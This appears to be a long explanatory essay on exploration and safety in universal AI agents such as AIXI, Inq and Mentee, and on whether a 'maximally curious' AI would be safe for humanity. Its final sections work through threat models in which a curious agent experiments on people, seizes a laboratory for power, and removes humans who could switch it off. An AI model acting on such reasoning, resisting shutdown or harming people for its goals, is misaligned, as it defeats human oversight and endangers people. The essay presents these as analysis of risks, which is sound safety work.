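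An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. For example, a robot might pass the same cliff every day, where a step forward would destroy it with a probability of at least 1 in 100. The theorem is that, for a strongly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation.

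The assumption, called "no heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose the robot has stepped forward at the cliff six times and never does so again, although it keeps passing the cliff. Consider a second world that matches the true one until the seventh step forward, after which every reward is 1 forever. This world is computable, so the guarantee covers it. The robot receives the same percepts in both worlds and behaves the same way, so it never takes the seventh step in the second world either. Each time it passes the cliff there, stepping forward would have a value of 1, while the value of what it does instead is lower by at least a fixed amount.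 This contradicts the guarantee, so the robot must step forward a seventh time. The same argument shows that it must step forward an eighth time, a ninth time, and so on forever.

The same argument applies to longer plans. If the robot completes the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it must also take the fifth step infinitely often, because in some computable world that step leads to heaven. By induction, the agent carries out every computable plan of fixed length infinitely often from any situation that keeps recurring.

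If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The robot can survive only if the opportunities stop recurring. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that recur on a positive share of all steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in worlds where they could reach a heaven.

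The term "incapacitated" is broad enough to include a robot that spends its life in a well-fenced laboratory where it can't destroy itself, even if its owners are satisfied with it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated, but they argue that an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer reach anything dangerous. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time before being destroyed or incapacitated.

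They find AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable in this light. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another either gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or never gives any. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. After a failed attempt at step 100, it assigns a probability of 102/103 to the second action never giving a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent chooses the certain reward of 1/2.

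In an online discussion of the theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant asked what guarantee could be weaker than weak optimality and still be useful. One reply was that there is probably no good answer. Requiring good behaviour across a distribution of plausible worlds comes close to maximising expected utility again, as AIXI does. A designer would then have to trust the prior, whose faults were the reason for adding exploration.

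### Does the theorem reach pure knowledge-seekers?

The theorem does not directly apply to an agent that ignores reward. In the gridworld, the information-seeking agent found the dispenser and walked on, so it was far from optimal at collecting reward. The optimality proof for Orseau's 2011 agent concerns the agent's own utility.

But a similar argument, which none of these papers contains, does apply to it. Suppose a knowledge-seeker has stepped forward at the cliff six times and never does so again. Imagine a world, not necessarily a heaven, that matches the true one until the seventh step forward and then sends a different percept. The two worlds have predicted every percept equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes, and stepping forward always has an expected information gain above some fixed minimum. But for a fixed horizon, the gain from the agent's best plan sinks towards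 zero, so stepping forward must eventually have a higher expected gain than any alternative, and the agent takes the seventh step.

So a knowledge-seeker also tries everything that fits within its horizon, and this conclusion requires no assumption about rewards. The event could be any kind of permanent loss, including the world overwriting the agent's code. The argument is only a sketch, and it may fail for horizons that move forward at every step or grow without limit.

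This does not contradict the 2013 claim if that claim is about what the agent prefers while it can still learn more elsewhere. How long that lasts depends on the world. If the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the seventh step being different, it expects to gain about 0.00002 bits by taking that step. It may first run every experiment that offers more, which could take longer than any practical timescale in a world with many such experiments.

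### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Researchers have proposed many ways of making exploration safer. An agent can plan for the worst plausible model of its world, practise in a simulator, or take only actions that it can probably undo. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, instead leaves all exploration to a mentor. It lets the mentor choose the action to gather information, and otherwise does what it expects to bring the most reward.

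Mentee starts with beliefs about the mentor's policy as well as about the world, and both priors have finite entropy. At each step, it calculates how much it would expect to learn about either if the mentor took over for m steps. The probability that it hands over control is the sum, over every length m and every starting point up to m − 1 steps ago, of

1/(m²(m + 1)) × the smaller of 1 and (η/m) × the expected information gain,

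where η again sets how curious the agent is. With η = 0.1, a one-step handover that offers 2 bits contributes 1/2 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. The formula closely resembles Inq's. The difference is that Inq looks for the most informative plan, while Mentee can only estimate what it would learn from whatever the mentor is likely to do.

If the effective horizon is bounded, the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor is guaranteed to go to zero, and the value of Mentee's policy is guaranteed to match or exceed the mentor's in the limit. Handovers stop for the same reason that Inq's exploration does. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, so it can detect when its own plan is worse.

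This guarantee is deliberately weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor never presses the blue button, Mentee may never find out what it does. Mentee also isn't safe in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that it could generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. They also assume a trustworthy mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying.

The mentor could instead veto dangerous actions, and they agree that this would be better if the mentor could always recognise the danger. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, so a mentor can demonstrate safe behaviour without being able to recognise a threat.

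The agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's total loss stays finite. This rule requires a finite number of fully observable states. In the general setting, a situation may never recur, so Mentee has to rely on information gain instead.

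Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 maze from the *AIXIjs* software, to which they added traps. Each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever, while a dispenser gives at most 1 a step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

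The comparison favours Mentee, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were. An agent that steps onto ten untried tiles has only an 11 per cent chance of missing every trap, and a single fall outweighs any reward the dispensers could give. The more interesting result is that Mentee beat its own mentor. It learned where the rewards were from wandering that was aimless but safe.

The method would suit a pure knowledge-seeker less well than it suits Mentee, which has a task to do between handovers. Without a task, the agent would have nothing to do until the mentor acted again, and it could learn only what the mentor happened to show it.

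### When the percepts end

In the traps described so far, the agent keeps receiving percepts, even if it sees only a blank wall. Death can be modelled more drastically, as a percept that never arrives. The universal mixture allows for this because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that a reward-maximiser treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

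Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on where 0 lies in the range of rewards. If no reward is negative, an agent that knows its world avoids an action certain to kill it at once, as long as another action has positive value. If every reward is negative, it takes such a fatal action whenever one is available.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the effect with a "perilous" world. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at each step count half as much as those at the step before. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1, and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the values become −2 and −1/3, so the dangerous action becomes the better choice.

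Expected information gain is never negative, so an information-seeking agent avoids certain death for the same reason that it avoids a known trap. A door that may kill the agent offers less expected information than one that may lead to a blank room, because death ends the agent's percepts before it can learn the outcome. The agent gains information only if it survives, which has a probability of 0.1 and brings log₂ 10 bits, so the expected gain falls from 0.469 bits to 0.332.

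Whether the mixture is normalised matters even more. The table applies Leike and Hutter's definitions to the deadly door, with ten steps left and no noise.

| Agent | Enter now | Never enter | Enter at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, not normalised | 0.512 | 1.0 | 1.232 |
| Entropy-seeking, normalised | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Information-seeking, normalised | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Normalisation makes the entropy-seeking agent plan as if it were sure to survive, because only worlds with a safe door assign any probability to percepts behind it. The agent expects 0.2 bits on each of the nine remaining steps, so it walks in at once, with a 90 per cent chance of dying. The information-seeking agent becomes more cautious and stays out, because its formula still gives the worlds with a safe door their original weight of 0.1 but no longer counts survival as information.

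Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving, whatever the true danger. Suppose it starts with two equally likely worlds, one harmless and one with a 50 per cent chance of death at every step. After it survives ten steps, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the harmless world. AIXI can still assign a high probability of death to actions it hasn't taken. A knowledge-seeker that updates in the same way would consider a dangerous experiment safer each time it survived it, but could still consider untried experiments dangerous.

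### A utility that is never positive

Square-KSA's utility, −ρ(h), is never above zero, so it creates the same problem as negative rewards. Without normalisation, an action that is certain to end the percepts scores 0, which is higher than the score of any experiment.

We can instead use c − ρ(h), where c is a constant. With c = 1, death scores 0, the same as knowing nothing, so it is no longer attractive. But the size of c determines how much risk the agent takes. Suppose the agent can wait in safety, which leaves ρ unchanged, or try an experiment that halves ρ if the agent survives. If the probability of survival is s, waiting is worth c − ρ and the experiment is worth s × (c − ρ/2).

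| Constant | Highest risk accepted at ρ = 1/2 | Highest risk accepted at ρ = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.05% |

With a positive constant, an agent becomes more cautious as it learns, because it has a higher score to lose by dying. A larger constant makes it more cautious at every stage. The goal of seeking knowledge doesn't determine which constant to use, so a designer who picks one is in effect deciding how much the agent should value being alive, apart from anything it might learn.

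Alternatively, the utility function can explicitly cover histories that end as well as those that go on forever, as in Wyeth and Hutter's definition. Their definition requires nonnegative utilities, and c − ρ(h) meets this requirement if c is at least 1. If we score an ended history by the same formula, using what the agent had learned by then, every outcome includes the same c, so the constant no longer affects any choice.

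Wyeth and Hutter's other interpretation, which treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and assumes the worst possible continuation, gives much the same result. For −ρ(h), the worst continuation is to learn nothing more, so silence can't score better than staying at the present level of knowledge, and adding a constant again makes no difference. They concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism.

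If an ended history keeps the score it had reached, the agent has no reason to seek death, but dying doesn't lower its score either. It will accept a 99 per cent risk of dying for an experiment that might halve ρ if the only alternative is to wait and learn nothing.

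## Whether a maximally curious machine would be safe

The dangers discussed so far are to the agent itself. Ring and Orseau recommended knowledge-seeking because the agent would not deceive itself, but this doesn't settle how it would treat people. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a "maximally curious" machine would keep humanity because humanity is interesting. His critics reply that such a machine might find a more interesting use for the matter people are made of, or might learn more from people by experimenting on them. Neither side backs its claim with calculations, but the formal models make that possible, and their results mostly support the critics.

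### Musk's proposal

In April 2023, Musk announced plans for an AI called TruthGPT. According to The Decoder (2023), he said that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to eradicate people, just as people would not exterminate chimpanzees. In July he launched xAI and said it would make its AI maximally curious instead of programming morality into it. TechCentral quotes him as saying that trying to understand the universe was "the best thing that I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint". Fortune (2023) reported him saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

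Musk has since become less confident that people will stay in charge. When he presented xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that superior machine intelligence would most likely be good for humanity, Fortune (2025) reported. He gave a longer version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread. It would also want to know where humanity is heading, he argued, so it would want humanity to continue. He added that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that his claims about Grok were "only probabilities".

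He repeated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview broadcast in October 2026. In the Chinese transcript, TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that a curious AI would foster humanity to see what becomes of it. He also says that a superintelligence would probably not care about us and leave us alone, as we leave chimpanzees alone in the forest. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because an AI that doesn't care about us has no reason to foster us. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him from the same conversation: "So I hope the AI is nice to us."

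By December, Musk had suggested a different reason for machines to keep humans, which was that humans could serve as a safeguard if advanced digital systems proved fragile (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*, 2026). This reason doesn't depend on curiosity, and it holds only until the machines can build a sturdier safeguard.

### Other uses for the same matter

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days of the launch in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. He added that even if people are more interesting than moon rocks, a curious AI might prefer a species of intelligent lizards, especially after studying people for a thousand years. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone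 Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans are not a ..." for producing truths.

We can test both sides with invented numbers. Suppose people who live as they wish yield 0.1 bits of information a step. A test that destroys them yields 1 bit once and nothing afterwards. Some other arrangement of the same matter yields 0.2 bits a step. This arrangement is either available at once or takes 100 steps to build, during which the agent learns nothing.

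| Horizon in steps | Leave people alone | Destructive test | Rearrange at once | Rearrange after building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 180 |

Leaving people alone beats the destructive test at any horizon beyond 10 steps, so Musk is right that a patient agent has a reason not to use people up for a single result. But the rearrangement yields twice as much information as people do, so it beats leaving them alone at every horizon if it is available immediately. If the agent must build it first, leaving people alone is the best choice only for horizons between 10 and 200 steps, and the rearrangement is better beyond that.

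Even without a rearrangement, the agent can watch people and still test them later. As with the door that may be a trap, an agent with a fixed end date does best to watch first and run the destructive test at the last step, while an agent with a moving horizon keeps postponing the test.

If an agent discounts the future so that each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, it loses 0.01 bits for every step it puts off the test. It therefore leaves people alone only while they yield more than 0.01 bits a step. If their yield starts at 0.1 bits and falls by 0.1 per cent at every step, it drops below that level after about 2,300 steps. Alexander gives a real example of interest waning in this way, in which scientists sometimes set up colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to other experiments once they knew.

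Assuming that the destructive test yields only 1 bit also favors Musk's argument. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan everybody, dispose of the originals and run simulations. If one scan revealed everything that 1,000 steps of watching would have shown, it would yield 100 bits at once, and watching the survivors would add nothing. An ideal Bayesian agent would not need the simulations, since it could work out their results from the scan.

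Patel asked Musk whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. "But we're more interesting than rocks," Musk answered. When Patel suggested that robots might be more interesting than humans, Musk replied that eliminating humanity would make room for only a few more robots, all identical, and would lose the information people hold.

This reply has some force. Suppose the first robot of a new design yields 0.2 bits a step and each copy yields half as much as the one before. The third robot yields 0.05 bits, less than people do, so the AI would have no reason to replace us with a galaxy full of copies. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't make the robots different from each other. Each new design would start at 0.2 bits again. Mowshowitz adds that one has to compare people with the best thing the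 AI could make, rather than with a trivial alternative like rocks.

An agent with plenty of spare matter could build its robots from asteroids and leave the Earth alone for a long time. It would replace people only when it expected to learn more from some other use of the matter in their bodies. Musk's argument could therefore hold if the agent ran out of things to learn from new designs sooner than from people, but he gives no reason to expect this.

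### Experiments and noise

People would have to fear being experimented on as well as being replaced. Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses, that poor sleep makes people unhappy and that unhappiness makes people sleep badly. If both predict the same records of ordinary life, watching people yields 0 bits of information about which is true. Keeping a random half of a group awake could settle the question and yield 1 bit. Alexander imagines a much larger experiment of this kind, in which half of humanity flourishes and the other half suffers as a control group.

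Any purely curious agent would leave people to live as they wish only if no intervention would teach it more. Musk pointed out to Patel that people have set aside protected zones for chimpanzees. But people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, partly to learn more about them.

Alexander also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that people would find very boring but that scores higher than anything they care about. His example is random noise, which is more complex than humans by some definitions. Noise is indeed a superstimulus for Shannon-KSA, and encrypted data is one for Schmidhuber's compression-seeker. An information-seeking agent, however, stops seeking noise once it recognises it.

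However, an agent that places no value on random noise would apply the same standard to people. If someone chooses tea or coffee at random and the agent already knows the odds, watching the choice teaches it nothing. The agent would therefore not value people merely for being hard to predict.

### Getting curiosity into a machine

A theorist can write information gain into an agent's definition, but developers train today's AI systems by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and many different aims can produce the behaviour they reward. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. The goal it actually learned could be certainty about every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because empty space leaves nothing to be uncertain about. Mowshowitz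 makes the same point about Musk's question of where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

An information-seeking agent would not make this mistake. Suppose a box holds one of eight equally likely objects. Opening it yields 3 bits of information. Destroying it unopened also leaves the agent certain about what is in the box now (nothing), but yields 0 bits, because the agent's hypotheses about what the box used to hold keep their weights. A small difference in the definition can therefore change what the agent does, and a developer who can only reward curious-looking behaviour may be unable to tell the two aims apart.

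Yudkowsky and Soares think xAI has already run into this difficulty. After the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that xAI could not foresee the effects of an instruction, but weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction was not about curiosity.

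Musk told Patel that reality is the best check on an AI, since a rocket with a design error blows up. He also wants tools that trace a model's mistakes or attempts at deception to their origin. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists were also good at finding the truth about physics, and that an AI could be right about physics while lying to people about what it had done. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* separates two reasons for wanting the truth that the phrase "maximal curiosity" can blur. Most people want true beliefs because they help with something else, while a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them for the sake of knowing. A rocket test can show whether the designer's beliefs were accurate, but not why the designer wanted accurate beliefs or what the rocket is for.

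Musk objects to the usual approach of programming morality into an AI because someone has to decide whose morality to use. He also fears that training a model to be good makes it easy to flip into the opposite, which people call the Waluigi effect. Alexander sympathises with the first worry but sees little evidence for the second, and he notes that the same effect would turn a curious AI into one that prefers moon dust to cities. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

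### Curiosity and power

A curious agent might also want more control over its surroundings than people would like to give it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the drive to reduce uncertainty leads universal agents to gather power, even where power brings no immediate reward. They measure power by empowerment, which is how much an agent's choices can affect what happens next:

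empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the next k actions and what follows them, given the history.

The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If eight levers each light a different lamp, an agent that can pull one of them has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the levers do nothing, its empowerment is 0.

Information gain is also a form of mutual information, but it links the percepts to the unknown environment instead of to the agent's actions, so an agent can have a lot of one kind of mutual information and none of the other.

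| Situation | Empowerment | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Eight levers that the agent knows light eight different lamps | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| A fixed telescope about to show one of eight equally likely skies | 0 bits | 3 bits |

An agent that maximised empowerment would seek control over its environment, while an information-seeking agent would seek observations it could learn from. Anyone who argues that curiosity leads directly to power has to explain why these two goals would usually lead to the same behaviour.

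Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns Self-AIXI, the variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions. They add a term that pulls the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, ζ, towards AIXI's optimal policy, π*. They then define a second quantity, which in simplified form is

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π* ‖ ζ),

where D is the divergence between the two policies over the next k steps. Earlier work had proved that the value of Self-AIXI's policy converges to that of AIXI's. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that D goes to zero and conclude that universal AI maximises variational empowerment.

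These results assume that the agent gives the true environment a positive prior weight, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment. The convergence result also requires the optimal policy to be among those the agent considers.

Even if all this is granted, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Equal value doesn't imply equal behaviour. If a red and a blue button are worth the same, Self-AIXI could always press red while π* presses blue, and D would never reach zero. If D does reach zero, variational empowerment only rises to the level of ordinary empowerment. With a starting divergence of 0.7 bits, an agent in the room with eight levers goes from 2.3 to 3 bits, and one in a locked cell where its actions have no effect goes from −0.7 to 0. Both have reached the maximum for their situation, so the equation doesn't imply that the agent in the cell would try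 to get out.

The result doesn't cover a knowledge-seeking agent either, because Self-AIXI pursues rewards. Information gain could replace the reward, but this would require a new convergence proof, because information gain depends on the agent's own beliefs. Hayashi and Takahashi write that their concerns extend to "an AI scientist pursuing scientific truth purely out of intellectual curiosity", but they don't prove this. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with fewer actions and less information. An information-seeking agent might well choose the first region too, but to learn more rather than to gain control.

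A simpler argument raises a similar worry without the theorem. Hayashi and Takahashi mention earlier work by Turner and colleagues in which power is a means to reward, and power can be a means to knowledge in the same way. Suppose an agent learns 0.1 bits per step from watching people. It could instead spend 20 steps taking over a laboratory, learning nothing during that time, and then learn 0.5 bits per step from the laboratory on top of the 0.1 from people. If it has more than 24 steps left at the start, it learns more by taking the laboratory. With 100 steps left, it learns 48 bits instead of 10.

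Suppose that people can switch the agent off for good, and that there is a 1 per cent chance at each of the 80 remaining steps that they will. The agent then expects to gain about 33 bits. If it got rid of the people, it would lose the 0.1 bits a step it gains from them but could run the laboratory undisturbed for 40 bits. A knowledge-seeker values survival only as a means of gaining information, but here it would gain more by removing the threat than it would lose by removing the people. If the chance of being switched off were 0.1 per cent at each step, it would expect about 46 bits with people around and would keep them. In this example, the agent's interest in people protects them only if they are unlikely to switch it off.
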